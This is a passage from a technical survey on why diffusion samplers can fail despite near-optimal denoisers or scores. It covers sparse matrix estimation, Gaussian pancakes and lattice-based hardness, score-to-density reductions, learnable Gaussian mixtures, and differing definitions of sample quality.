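where m̂₊ is the average of the N endpoints. A direct estimate gives slightly different constants. The mean of the endpoint distribution is off by at most twice the total variation distance, which contributes at most 4ε′ after squaring, and averaging N runs leaves a random error of at most 1/N. Either version is sufficient for the argument.

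Without rounding, the blurring term ε₀ equals 1 for sparse matrices, because a blurred distribution gives zero probability to any finite set of points, so the bound is uninformative. The entries of uuᵀ are 0 or ±1/k, which is ±0.0001 in the example with n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000. At T = n², the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.000001 per entry. Rounding every entry to the nearest allowed value therefore removes the blur almost without error, and ε′ is again about √(2ε).

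With ε = 0.0002 and N = 100, Montanari and Vu's bound is 0.06, and the direct estimate is 0.09. The new denoiser evaluates m̂ N·T/Δ times, where Δ is the step size, so it runs in polynomial time if the sampler does. But the conjecture implies that at t = 300,000, in the hard range, every efficient denoiser differs from m by a mean squared distance of nearly 1, so no efficient drift that depends only on y and t can follow the ideal path this closely.

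Montanari and Vu also prove a version that allows small displacements of the path. It measures the distance between simulated and ideal paths by how far probability mass would have to move, and calls this distance ε. In exchange, m̂ must not change by more than L/d per unit change in y. An initial displacement can then grow by a factor of at most e^{θL}, and the error term becomes

ε′ = 2e^{θL}ε + 1/√θ.

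This version requires a much smaller ε than it appears to. With L = 1, reducing the last term to 0.25 requires θ = 16, and the other term is then equally small only if ε is below about 10⁻⁸.

### Why correct outputs are not enough

The reduction uses the sampler's drift from a chosen point in the middle of the path. Access to finished samples alone would not help. Anyone can generate as many sparse rank-one matrices as they like, so if denoising them is hard, it is hard even with unlimited samples.

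Even full access to the drift does not help if only the outputs are accurate. A sampler can take one step of pure noise, use the resulting y to choose a random sparse matrix x′, and then add n·x′ to its position in a single huge step. From then on, the signal is strong enough for the spectral method to find x′ in y, so the drift can keep pointing towards x′ without a stored seed. This drift is efficient, depends only on y and t, and produces nearly perfect samples when √n ≪ k ≪ n. But its paths look nothing like the ideal ones, and starting it from a noisy observation in the hard range does not reveal x.

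An accurate path is not enough either if the sampler can store a seed. Suppose the drift x′ in Montanari and Vu's counterexample came from a separate random number generator instead of the sampler's own noise. The path would then be t x′ + W_t, which has exactly the ideal distribution, so the KL divergence would be zero. But if we started this sampler from a given observation y, it would move towards a matrix unrelated to y. The reduction excludes this case by requiring the drift to depend only on y and t.

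For drifts of that form, we can also calculate how far an efficient simulation must stray. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the order opposite to the one in the reduction, Girsanov's theorem, a standard result on random processes, gives its value as

½ ∫ E‖m(y_t, t) − m̂(y_t, t)‖² dt

for very small steps, averaged over ideal paths. With n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, the squared difference is nearly 1 between t = 92,000 and t = 500,000 for every efficient m̂, if the conjecture holds. The divergence is then at least about 204,000, so an efficient sampler cannot even approximately reproduce the ideal path. But as the sampler with the huge step shows, a path can be completely wrong and still end at a correct sample. Whether a trained sampler's outputs are also wrong depends on which drift the training selects.

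## Theorems on diffusion samplers with efficient denoisers

If no efficient algorithm comes close to the posterior mean m in the hard range, training can at best approach the lowest score-matching loss E‖m̂(y_t, t) − x‖² that a polynomial-time denoiser can achieve. Montanari and Vu study denoisers that are near-optimal in this weaker sense. They construct some that produce badly wrong samples (Theorem 1) and prove that all those satisfying a smoothness condition do so (Theorem 3).

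Both results are consistent with Chen and colleagues' theorem that accurate denoising leads to accurate sampling, because that theorem measures accuracy by the distance to m.

### A near-optimal denoiser that samples only noise

Theorem 1 modifies an efficient denoiser m̂₀. It makes two assumptions, each of which may fail only with probability smaller than any fixed power of 1/n.

The first assumption is that below t_alg, the output of m̂₀ on noisy data is close to zero. A good efficient denoiser should behave this way. Suppose that at some t in the hard range no efficient denoiser has an error below 1 − η. This also applies to every rescaled copy c·m̂₀, whose error is 1 − 2cE⟨m̂₀, x⟩ + c²E‖m̂₀‖² because x has length 1. Choosing the best c gives

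(E⟨m̂₀, x⟩)² ≤ η E‖m̂₀‖².

If m̂₀ does at least as well as always returning zero, then E‖m̂₀‖² ≤ 2E⟨m̂₀, x⟩. Together, the two inequalities give E‖m̂₀‖² ≤ 4η. So a denoiser that can't recover the signal keeps its error low by keeping its output close to zero.

The second assumption is that above t_alg, an efficient test φ can distinguish noisy data from pure noise. It returns 1 if y_t contains a signal and 0 if not. For sparse matrices with √n ≪ k ≪ n, the top eigenvalue of the average of y_t and its transpose provides such a test. The noise eigenvalues of this average reach √(2nt), while the signal produces one near t + n/2. The difference is (√t − √(n/2))², which is zero at the threshold t = n/2 and grows as t increases further. At t = n it is about 0.086n, while the top eigenvalue's fluctuations are at most of order √n.

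The modified denoiser m̂ follows two rules:

1. Below t_alg, return m̂₀(y, t) if its length is under a small cutoff, and zero otherwise.
2. Above t_alg, return m̂₀(y, t) if φ finds a signal in y, and zero otherwise.

On real noisy data, these rules almost never change the output. If all outputs have length at most 1, the squared error is at most 4, so the rules change the loss by at most four times the probability that one takes effect.

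The sampler, however, starts from zero with no hidden x. Before t_alg, the cutoff keeps the drift small, so the simulated path is noise plus a small displacement. With a cutoff of 0.01, for example, the displacement at t_alg = n/2 is at most 0.005n and shifts each eigenvalue by at most that amount. After t_alg, the test detects no signal, and it continues to detect none because its margin grows with t. The drift is therefore zero, the sampler adds only fresh noise, and the final output is close to the zero matrix.

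The ideal process also starts from pure noise, but it moves towards a candidate matrix earlier. The best-scoring candidate in pure noise has a score of about √(t·t_Bayes). At t = t_Bayes this equals t, the score of a real signal, and the posterior mean steers the path towards that candidate. An efficient denoiser cannot find it, and by the time efficient methods begin to work, the best candidate in pure noise scores lower than a real signal would. For n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, the best candidate at t = 500,000 scores about 214,000, while a real signal would score 500,000.

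Montanari and Vu apply Theorem 1 to the sparse matrix target with √n ≪ k ≪ n. The modified denoiser's loss exceeds the original's by less than any fixed power of 1/n, yet the samples it generates are at Wasserstein distance at least 1 − o(1) from the target. This distance is the smallest average distance probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Every matrix in the target has length 1, so always outputting the zero matrix would give a distance of 1, and the sampler does no better asymptotically.

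The construction doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Montanari and Vu need one only to conclude that m̂'s loss is close to the best that any efficient denoiser can achieve. A few generated samples would make the problem obvious, but a validation set of noisy matrices would not reveal it, because m̂ reconstructs the hidden matrices almost perfectly above the threshold and does as well as known efficient methods below it.

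They reach the same conclusion for the very sparse case, k ≪ √n, where a search for large individual entries replaces the eigenvalue test. Tensor PCA is another such target. We can sample a rank-one tensor by drawing n random signs and using products of q of these signs as its entries. If we scale the tensor to length 1, the thresholds from the earlier table become t_Bayes of order n and t_alg of order n^(q/2). For q = 3 and n = 10,000, these are about 10,000 and 1,000,000.

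### Why a low loss does not settle the matter

Theorem 1 shows that a bad near-optimal denoiser exists, but a good one exists too. Suppose that just above t_alg, whenever the test finds no signal, the denoiser takes the huge step described in the previous section, towards a random sparse matrix x′. Real noisy data almost never trigger this step, so the loss is practically the same as that of the denoiser whose samples always end near zero. But the simulated path always triggers it, so the sampler produces nearly perfect samples.

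Both constructions work because score matching hardly constrains a denoiser on inputs that are rare in the training data. *The Tractability Landscape of Sampling with Inexact Scores* (2026) uses the same weakness to prove an impossibility result without any computational assumption. The proof uses two one-dimensional Gaussian distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and R, whose scores are −x and −x + R. A single function can match the first score near 0 and the second near R, switching between them where both distributions have little probability. For R = 30, if the switch begins at 10, the mean squared error under the first Gaussian is below 10⁻²⁰. An algorithm given only this function cannot determine which of the two distributions it should sample from, so no algorithm can guarantee a total variation error of at most 1/3 for both.

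A diffusion sampler avoids this problem because it also uses the scores at higher noise levels. With enough added noise, the two Gaussians overlap, and no function can be close to both scores. For the sparse matrix target, the higher noise levels include the hard range.

### Smooth denoisers

Theorem 3 excludes sudden jumps. It says that, assuming the conjectured hardness below t_alg, an efficient denoiser samples incorrectly if it meets three conditions:

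- Its loss is close to the lowest that any efficient denoiser can achieve.
- Its output is small when the input is pure noise.
- Above t_alg it is Lipschitz continuous with constant C/t, which means that ‖m̂(y, t) − m̂(y′, t)‖ ≤ (C/t)‖y − y′‖ for any two inputs y and y′.

Dividing the input y by t gives a rough estimate of x, and the last condition means that moving this estimate by some distance moves the output by at most C times that distance. C cannot be much below 1, because the denoiser has to map pure noise to nearly zero and the same noise plus t x to nearly x.

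Training on the original target does not guarantee the condition on pure noise, because every training example contains a signal and the loss does not directly constrain the output for pure noise. Montanari and Vu therefore also consider a mixed target, which is the zero matrix with probability 1/2 and a random sparse matrix otherwise. Half of the training inputs are then pure noise, for which the correct output is zero. If a denoiser has a near-optimal loss, its output on pure noise must be small, so training enforces the condition. The hidden jump towards x′ no longer works, because half of the training data would trigger it and greatly increase the loss.

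To see why these conditions cause failure, compare the simulated path with a path of pure noise that uses the same random numbers. Let r_t be the distance between them. Below t_alg, a near-optimal denoiser returns almost nothing on noise, so suppose that r_t is still small at the threshold. If the output on pure noise has length at most η, the Lipschitz condition limits the drift on the simulated path to η + (C/t)r_t, and r_t cannot grow faster than that. For C = 2, this gives

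r_t/t ≤ (r_{t_alg}/t_alg)·(t/t_alg) + η(t/t_alg − 1).

If η and r_{t_alg}/t_alg are both 0.001, then r_t/t is at most 0.019 when t is ten times the threshold, and the denoiser's output has length at most 0.039. A correct sampler would produce a matrix of length 1 in half its runs. The Wasserstein error is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.039, or about 0.46. The bound weakens over much longer runs, so η must be smaller for the bound to remain useful.

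Convergence proofs for diffusion samplers often assume similar smoothness. In the notation used here, a score estimate with Lipschitz constant L satisfies the condition with C of about 1 + L/t, so at t = 500,000, even L = 1,000,000 gives a C of only about 3. *Sublinear iterations can suffice even for DDPMs* (2025), which analyses the standard random diffusion sampler, calls a Lipschitz assumption on the score estimator natural.

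Still, the C/t condition excludes some good denoisers. When x is either +1 or −1, the best denoiser is tanh(y). Its slope at y = 0 is 1 at every t, so it violates the condition once t exceeds C. A diffusion sampler often has to choose between alternatives such as +1 and −1, and a good denoiser can be very steep near such a choice.

### What steep denoisers could do

Theorem 3 does not cover denoisers that violate the Lipschitz condition. If "near-optimal" only means that the excess loss tends to zero, this condition cannot simply be dropped, because a denoiser could put a detectable pattern in the simulated path and change its later output in response.

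If n = 1,000,000, k = 10,000 and the denoiser adds 0.04 to one fixed entry of its output for t between 250,000 and 500,000, the loss at those signal strengths rises by about 0.04² = 0.0016. However, that entry of the simulated path shifts by 10,000, which is 14 standard deviations of the noise at t = 500,000. Real noisy data practically never contain such a large value, with or without a signal. Just above t_alg, the denoiser can therefore detect this shift and, in half of the runs, move its output towards a random sparse matrix. This gives a nearly correct sampler for the mixed target, with an added loss of order (log n)²/n, which tends to zero.

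Girsanov's theorem limits how well such marks can be hidden. If the squared length of a denoiser's output on pure noise, summed over the whole run, tends to zero, then no test can distinguish the simulated path from pure noise, and the denoiser fails however steep it is. In the example the sum is about 0.0016 × 250,000 = 400, which is far too large for this argument to apply.

Training is unlikely to find this trick, since score matching penalises the mark and does not reward the jump. It is still open whether the steep denoisers that training does produce can escape the failure in some other way. *Perfect diffusion is TC^0* (2025) finds a similar divide between ideal and arbitrary drifts. A diffusion model with exact score matching can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that fixed-depth circuits can handle, while one with a deliberately bad drift can carry out any computation. The paper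 also leaves open the case of a network that approximates the score, but conjectures that a fixed Lipschitz bound would remove the extra power on compact spaces.

### The neural-network experiment

Montanari and Vu tested their prediction on the mixed target with n = 350 and k = 20, comparing a spectral denoiser, a denoiser based on power iteration and a trained graph neural network. A graph neural network treats the matrix as a table of links between n vertices and repeatedly updates each vertex using information from the others. Relabelling the vertices only relabels the output, so the training examples don't need to include the hidden entries in every possible position.

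The training data covered about 3% of the possible outcomes. If the outcomes are the 2²⁰ sign patterns on a fixed set of 20 positions, 3% would be about 31,000 training examples. The outcomes cannot be all sparse matrices of this size, because there are about 10³⁸ of them.

The network denoised better than the spectral methods but did not get past the barrier at t = n/2 = 175. When it served as the drift of a diffusion sampler, the samples collapsed towards zero. Their Wasserstein error was at least 0.48. The predicted value was 0.50, the error of a sampler that always returns zero. An average sample length of 0.02 would guarantee an error of at least 0.48, because the average length in the target is 0.5.

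This makes the theorems more relevant to practice, because nobody designed the network to fail. It learned to recognise pure noise because the training loss required it, and its own sampler then gave it only pure noise. Montanari and Vu conclude that one should be cautious about choosing diffusion when other sampling methods are available.

However, the experiment is weak evidence for a computational barrier. The predicted hard range is narrow at this size, and the transition at its upper end is blurred. At t = 250, well above the threshold, the signal's eigenvalue exceeds the edge of the noise spectrum by about 6.7, while the top noise eigenvalue fluctuates by about 5. Nobody can compute the posterior mean over 10³⁸ candidates by brute force, so it is unclear how much better an ideal denoiser would do at this size.

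The network may also have failed for ordinary reasons, such as too few layers or too little training. Mirafzali and Marinescu cite a 2023 result by Mei and Wu that deep networks can represent denoisers for some high-dimensional models by imitating the steps of a known iterative algorithm. A network that works above t = n/2 may be doing something similar. For a network to work below t = n/2, training would have to find an algorithm that specialists believe does not exist. People have failed to find one for decades, so one failed training run adds little evidence that none exists.

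A more informative experiment would train networks at several values of n and check whether denoising always begins near t/n = 1/2, and whether larger networks move this point. It could also train the same architecture to denoise the vector u directly, since an exact efficient denoiser exists for u. If samples of u were good but samples of uuᵀ collapsed, poor training in general would be a less likely explanation for the collapse.

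### Limits on speed and the choice of path

*Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (2026) proves a limit on diffusion samplers that does not depend on denoising being hard. A sampler that has only accurate score estimates must query them about √d times in dimension d, up to logarithmic factors, even for smooth targets. For a 350 × 350 matrix, √d is 350. Useful information about the target can be confined to a narrow window of noise levels, so the sampler must query about √d different levels to find it.

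This kind of limit remains even when a sampler runs many score queries at once. *Lower Bounds for Parallel Diffusion Sampling* (2026) shows that, with polynomially many score queries in each round, the number of rounds must still grow as a power of the dimension in the worst case. In its examples, the information needed for a correct sample lies in a sequence of blocks, and the sampler must uncover each block before it can use the next.

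These computational requirements are polynomial, so they slow a sampler without making sampling infeasible. In Montanari and Vu's example, adding steps does not help because the denoiser's output is close to zero at every step.

However, *Generating from Discrete Distributions Using Diffusions* (2026) shows that changing the path can help for XORSAT, the problem of finding a random solution to a system of equations modulo 2. The sampler uses masked diffusion, which starts with all variables hidden and fills them in one by one. A common heuristic is to start with the variables the model is most confident about. For XORSAT, when belief propagation supplies the estimates, this heuristic has exactly the same success rate as a random order. Belief propagation either determines a variable completely or gives both values equal probability, so its confidence can't be used to choose among the undetermined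 variables.

An order based on the structure of the equations works much better. A procedure repeatedly removes a variable that appears in only one remaining equation, along with that equation. The sampler then fills in the variables in reverse order. When it reaches a removed variable, the other variables in that variable's equation already have values, so the equation determines its value. If the procedure removes all the equations, every run produces a valid solution.

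## Learning the score from data

In the examples so far, we know the target distribution μ, and the obstacle is computing its best denoiser. A generative model also has to learn a denoiser from samples, which can be hard even when the best denoiser is a short formula that is easy to evaluate. For the distributions below, the difficulty would disappear if we knew μ.

### Gaussian pancakes

The standard example is the Gaussian pancakes, which Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced in 2017. They differ from a standard Gaussian only along a secret unit vector u, where the probability is concentrated in thin, evenly spaced layers. The layers near the middle carry the most probability, as on a bell curve.

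In *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation*, Song describes the layers with a spacing parameter γ and a thickness parameter σ. If the overall standard deviation is 1, the layers are about 2.5/γ apart and each has a standard deviation of about σ. For example, in d = 10,000 dimensions with γ = 200 and σ = 0.0003, the layers are 0.0125 apart, about 42 times their thickness. Most of the line along u then has almost no probability mass, so the distribution is far from a standard Gaussian in total variation.

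The layers are obvious when the data are projected onto u, but they blur quickly in other directions. At an angle θ from u, the projected density differs from a bell curve by a ripple of relative height about 2 exp(−πγ² sin²θ). In the example, this is 43% at 0.2 degrees, 0.014% at half a degree, and 5 parts in 10¹⁷ at one degree. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions is almost perpendicular to u, so the layers are invisible when the data are projected onto it.

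The samples nevertheless contain enough information to find u. Song analyses a brute-force search over a fine grid of directions. For each candidate v, it projects the samples onto v and averages a periodic function that peaks where the layers would be. The expected average rises as v gets closer to u. If γσ stays bounded, polynomially many samples suffice to identify the best candidate. But the grid spacing must be about 1/γ, which in the example means more than 10^23,000 candidates.

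Once u is known, the score is simple. At a point x it equals

−x + f(u·x) u,

where f is a function of one variable that pushes the point towards the nearest layer. Adding noise only thickens the layers, so the formula has the same form at every noise level. Song notes that residual networks, a common architecture, can approximate it efficiently. The network needs one projection and one wavy function, so a failure to learn it would not come from a lack of capacity.

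Such a failure would barely show in the validation loss. At signal strength t = 1,000,000, the noise in y_t/t has a standard deviation of 0.001 per coordinate, small enough that we can tell which layer a point came from. A denoiser that treats the data as plain Gaussian has a total squared error of about 0.01. Knowing u improves the estimate in only one of 10,000 directions, so the best denoiser lowers this error by less than one part in 10,000. The failure is much easier to see in the score, which Song measures with the data at their original scale, where converting a denoiser to a score multiplies errors by about t. On that scale, the score from the plain Gaussian denoiser is off by about 960.

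### A test built from scores

The earlier claim that efficient algorithms cannot tell Gaussian pancakes from a standard Gaussian depends on standard assumptions from lattice-based cryptography. Unlike tensor PCA, this problem does not become easy with enough data.

Song proves that accurate scores would make it easy. Suppose that an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine, takes the unknown distribution and returns score estimates ŝ at each of the noise levels a diffusion sampler uses. The noising process here keeps the overall scale fixed, so a standard Gaussian remains a standard Gaussian at every noise level and its score is always −z. The test works as follows:

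1. Draw fresh points z from a standard Gaussian.
2. At each noise level, average ‖ŝ(z) + z‖² over these points.
3. Take the largest of the averages, an estimate of Δ = max E‖ŝ(z) + z‖². Answer "Gaussian" if it is below a cutoff of order 1/log d, and "pancakes" otherwise.

If the data are Gaussian, the true score is −z, so accurate estimates make Δ small. If the data come from a pancake distribution, the guarantee on ŝ applies only to noisy pancake samples, but the test evaluates ŝ on other points, so showing that Δ must be large requires the theorem of Chen and colleagues that accurate scores lead to accurate samples.

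The argument is by contradiction. A diffusion sampler depends on its target only through the scores. If Δ were small, the estimates would also be accurate scores for a standard Gaussian, so by the theorem the sampler's output would be close to a standard Gaussian. But the estimates are accurate for the pancakes too, so the same output would be close to them. The two distributions would then be close to each other, but their total variation distance exceeds 1/2.

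The theorem also determines the required accuracy, because its error bound contains the score error times the square root of the length of the noising process. That length must be of order log d, so a score error of order 1/√(log d) is small enough. The theorem also requires that the scores not change too abruptly, and Song proves that their rate of change is at most of order 1/σ⁴, which is polynomial in d as long as the layers are not extremely thin.

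Most Gaussian points fall between the layers, where ŝ can be arbitrarily large, so a few huge values could ruin the average. Song therefore replaces every output longer than about √d + 1/σ² with zero. This changes almost nothing on noisy data from either distribution, and polynomially many points then give a reliable average.

An efficient learner with error O(1/√(log d)) would therefore solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The same holds for a learner whose running time grows like 2^(1/ε²) in the error ε, because that time is polynomial in d when ε is of order 1/√(log d).

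The result concerns scores and does not carry over directly to samples. A sampler that outputs only standard Gaussian vectors would pass every efficient test, although its distribution is wrong. The test needs access to the model's score estimates. As Song points out, these estimates contain information about u that no efficient algorithm can obtain from any number of genuine samples.

### From scores to densities

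Chewi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more general argument. They show that accurate scores let one calculate the probability density at most points, so the scores must be hard to estimate whenever the density is.

The calculation starts from a known identity. Take a point x₀ and add noise for a time τ, which gives X_τ = e^(−τ) x₀ + √(1−e^(−2τ)) Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian vector. Let s_τ be the score of the target distribution after noising for time τ. Then, for a long total time T,

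−log P(x₀) ≈ ∫₀^T E[‖s_τ(X_τ)‖² + 2⟨s_τ(X_τ), Z⟩/√(1−e^(−2τ))] dτ + dT + (d/2) log(2πe).

The integrand is the score-matching loss on noisy copies of the single point x₀, up to a term that does not depend on the score. Less probable points have larger losses. The identity comes from tracking the log-density along the noising process. The log-density starts at log P(x₀) and ends near the average log-density of a standard Gaussian, and the scores determine how fast it changes in between.

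A one-dimensional standard Gaussian, whose score is −x at every noise level, provides a check. The integral plus T tends to (x₀² − 1)/2, which is −0.5 at x₀ = 0 and 4 at x₀ = 3. The difference of 4.5 correctly implies that the density at 0 is e^4.5 ≈ 90 times the density at 3.

Chewi and colleagues estimate the integral by choosing noise levels at random, adding noise to x₀ and averaging the results. The output is within a small factor of the true density except on a set of small probability. However, this requires a score error of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, because the error is multiplied by the length of a score vector, which is typically of order √d.

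The method applies to Gaussian mixtures. In the Gaussian pancakes distribution, the layers far from the centre have almost no probability, so cutting them off leaves a mixture of finitely many Gaussians, one per remaining layer. Given a density estimate, one can easily distinguish this mixture from a standard Gaussian by drawing fresh samples, comparing the estimated density at each with the Gaussian density, and answering "pancakes" if the two clearly disagree at any sample. With the constants in the proof, 66 fresh samples are enough to do better than guessing.

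If Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem from lattice-based cryptography, has no polynomial-time algorithm, then for any constant ε > 0, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d and the number of components can learn the scores of general mixtures with about d^ε components to accuracy 1/√(d log d). Under a stronger assumption about LWE, the same holds for mixtures with about (log d)^(1+ε) components.

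For pancakes, Song's result is stronger, and Chewi and colleagues say it already implies theirs. Ignoring constants, at d = 10,000 Song rules out efficient learning to within an error of about 0.33, while the density argument rules it out only to within about 0.0033. But the density argument applies to any family with reasonably smooth scores and bounded second moments. Song had asked which assumptions would exclude pancakes and still allow realistic data. The density argument partly answers this, because any such assumption must at least make the density efficiently estimable.

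### The lattice assumption and the low-degree evidence

In LWE, one receives random vectors a, each with the value of a·s plus a small error, modulo a whole number q, and tries to recover the secret vector s. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would find s. Pancakes are a continuous analogue of this problem, where u corresponds to s and the layer thickness corresponds to the errors.

Two reductions connect pancakes to lattices, which are regular grids of points in high-dimensional space. In 2021 Bruna and colleagues showed that for γ ≥ 2√d and layers no thinner than an inverse power of d, an efficient test for pancakes would give an efficient quantum algorithm for standard lattice problems, such as approximating the length of the shortest nonzero vector. In 2022 Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan reduced LWE to the pancakes problem. If LWE requires subexponential time, the pancakes problem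 is therefore hard for γ as small as (log d)^(1+ε).

The lattice problems in the earlier reduction are worst-case problems, so a fast test for randomly oriented pancakes would solve them for every lattice. The planted clique conjecture has no similar worst-case basis, because it assumes that a random problem is hard.

The low-degree method also predicts that pancakes are hard. In the Hermite expansion of the layered density along u, the odd coefficients vanish by symmetry. A formula in Song's proof implies that, for thin layers and degrees up to about 2πγ², the squared coefficient of even degree j is about four times the probability that a Poisson variable with mean 2πγ² equals j. For γ = 200, the mean is about 251,000 and the standard deviation is about 500, so the squared coefficients up to degree 240,000 add up to less than 10⁻¹¹⁰.

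Combining polynomially many samples does not make up for such small coefficients. With γ = 2√d, the low-degree advantage tends to zero for degrees up to a constant multiple of d. If degree D corresponds to a running time of about exp(D), this suggests that the problem takes exponential time, roughly as long as the brute-force search takes. Lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms also indicate that the problem is hard. Chewi and colleagues note that such bounds for density estimation carry over directly to score estimation, since these algorithms may do unlimited computation between queries.

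The low-degree calculation wrongly predicts hardness when the layers are exponentially thin. Its result hardly changes from the case of thicker layers, but lattice basis reduction can then find u in polynomial time. The cryptographic argument avoids this error because it requires thicker layers. It also covers every polynomial-time algorithm, not only low-degree polynomials. Unlike the low-degree bound, however, it would no longer hold if someone found a fast algorithm for LWE.

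In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some lattice problems. The attack applies to module lattices, whose algebraic structure makes encryption more efficient, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers. The hardness of pancakes rests on plain LWE and general lattices, which lack this structure, and Anthropic reported no better attack on those. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that earlier practical attacks essentially ignored the algebraic structure, while the new one depends on it.

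CIRG adds that other results in the same collection strengthen the theoretical basis of cryptography with unstructured lattices. It also mentions separate classical attacks that take slightly less than exponential time, but these too apply to structured lattices. Earlier in 2026, Simon announced a result that could have formed part of a quantum attack on LWE itself. fprox discussed the possible damage in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* and later added "No!" to the title. As of early December 2026, the evidence that pancakes are hard was therefore intact.

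### Families whose scores can be learned

Wibisono and colleagues proved that if a distribution is assumed only to have light tails and a smooth score, the number of samples needed to learn the score grows exponentially with the dimension. Learning can therefore fail even with unlimited computation, so positive results assume some further structure.

Mei and Wu show that networks can represent the denoiser when the data come from a graphical model, in which many variables influence one another, and variational inference, a fast approximate method, works well for that model. According to Song, they also show that polynomially many samples are then enough to learn the score. However, Gaussian pancakes also have a simple score and need only polynomially many samples, so these two properties alone do not guarantee that training can find the score in reasonable time.

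For Gaussian mixtures, there are also guarantees on computing time. Shah and colleagues showed that a small network can efficiently learn the score of a mixture of two spherical Gaussians. *Learning general Gaussian mixtures with efficient score matching* (Chen, Kontonis and Shah, 2024) covers k components of different shapes, provided that the mixture is well-conditioned. According to Chewi and colleagues' summary of this result, learning the score to accuracy ζ takes about d^poly(k/ζ) samples and steps, which is polynomial in d when k and ζ are fixed. Under the lattice assumptions, the hardness of pancakes rules out an algorithm for general mixtures that is polynomial in both d and k.

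*Learning Mixtures of Gaussians Using Diffusion Models* (Gatmiry, Kelner and Lee, 2024) allows many components but requires them to be spherical with equal variance. The result also covers continuous mixtures, such as points on a curved surface blurred by Gaussian noise. The centres must lie in k balls of radius R, and every region of that size around a centre must have enough probability. The algorithm works through a series of noise levels. At each level, it uses the score from the previous one to cluster the samples, then fits a polynomial in each cluster. The running time is roughly d^poly(log(1/ε), R/σ), where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise and ε the target accuracy. If R/σ is bounded and ε is an inverse power of d, this is quasi-polynomial, meaning the exponent of d grows only like a power of log d.

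Do and Dao (2026), in *Optimal recovery from moments and polynomial-time density estimation for Gaussian location mixtures*, have since shown how to learn a sampler for finite mixtures of this kind, with arbitrary centres and weights, in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. The best earlier bound without restrictions on the centres was quasi-polynomial. Their algorithm estimates moments instead of scores, so it remains open whether score matching can achieve the same bound.

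In one step, the learner splits each sample X into X + g and X − g, where g is fresh Gaussian noise with the same variance as the component. Given the component that produced X, the two copies are independent. The learner uses one to assign the sample to a cluster and the other to estimate the shape of that cluster, so the assignment does not bias the estimate.

The key assumption is that the components all have the same spherical shape. Do and Dao point out that with arbitrary shapes, statistical-query lower bounds force the running time's exponent to grow with k. Each layer of the pancakes is a Gaussian, extremely thin along u and wide in every other direction. Building the example distribution from spherical Gaussians as narrow as its layers would take about 10^35,000 of them. Wider spherical noise would erase the layers. At a standard deviation of 0.02, less than twice the distance between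 layers, the ripple along u shrinks to about 10⁻²², and the plain Gaussian score becomes almost exactly right.

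## Hardness for every sampler, and what counts as a good sample

The pancake results concern learned scores, and the sparse matrix results concern denoisers, so neither applies to a learner that uses no scores or denoisers. To cover every sampler, a hardness theorem must let the learner output any efficient program, whether or not it resembles a diffusion model.

Such a theorem must cover a family of target distributions, because if a single target has an efficient sampler, a learner can ignore its training data and output that sampler. The targets must therefore differ in something the learner doesn't know, such as the direction u of the pancakes.

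The theorem must also measure the learned sampler's accuracy with the training data held fixed. Otherwise a program that always returns its first training example would count as perfect, because when the training set is random, that example has exactly the target distribution.

### Three standards of success

It remains to define a good sample. Three definitions are in use. Each takes a class of functions f and looks for the largest difference between the average of f over the sampler's outputs and its average over the target:

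- Total variation distance allows every f with values between 0 and 1, however long it takes to compute.
- Wasserstein distance allows every f that changes by at most 1 when its input moves by a distance of 1. This is equivalent to the earlier definition in terms of moving probability mass.
- The weakest standard allows only functions with values between 0 and 1 that a polynomial-time test can compute, and requires the difference to be smaller than any fixed power of 1/d. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability.

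If every possible output has length at most 1, the Wasserstein distance is at most twice the total variation distance, which is why Montanari and Vu state their results in Wasserstein distance. A Wasserstein error near 1 implies a total variation error of at least about 1/2, but the total variation error can be large even when the Wasserstein error is tiny. For example, if noise of standard deviation 10⁻⁹ is added to each entry of the outputs of a correct sampler for sparse matrices with a million entries, the outputs move by only about 10⁻⁶. The total variation error still rises to 1, and a program that checks for exact zeros rejects every output.

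Gaussian pancakes fail in a different way. In the earlier example the layers are 0.0125 apart, so a standard Gaussian vector, whose length is about 100, has to move only about 0.003 on average to reach a nearby layer. A sampler that outputs standard Gaussian vectors is therefore almost perfect in Wasserstein distance, and it doesn't need to find the secret direction to do that well. It is also perfect by the weakest standard and fails only in total variation.

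*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that a sampler can also pass every efficient test and still be far from the target distribution in Wasserstein distance. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator is trained to produce outputs that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real data. The proof assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. These functions stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one, and each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

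Suppose such a function stretches 1,000 bits to 2,000. It has at most 2^1,000 outputs among 2^2,000 possible strings, and a typical random string differs from all of them in at least about 11% of its positions. The outputs are therefore far from uniform in Wasserstein distance. Chen, Li and colleagues use this idea to construct, for many continuous targets, small constant-depth networks whose outputs no discriminator of polynomial size and smoothness can distinguish from the target. They also trained a discriminator against one such generator, and it could not distinguish the outputs from uniform bits.

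### When noise passes every test

These distinctions are a problem for arguments based on the hardness of detection. If no efficient test can distinguish planted data from noise, a sampler that outputs noise passes every efficient test, so the weakest standard for a good sample is trivial to meet.

Giving the test access to the training data doesn't help. Suppose a test receives N pancake samples and one more vector, and must decide whether that vector is another pancake sample or a standard Gaussian. No efficient test can tell N + 1 pancake samples from N + 1 Gaussian vectors. An efficient test also can't tell N pancake samples and one Gaussian vector from N + 1 Gaussian vectors, because if it could, we could use it to tell N pancake samples from N Gaussian vectors by adding a Gaussian vector to the list. Since efficient tests can't tell either case from pure noise, they can't tell the two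 cases from each other.

The weakest standard is still useful in practice. Song mentions work by Christ and colleagues on watermarking language model output, where computational indistinguishability guarantees that the watermark does not reduce quality.

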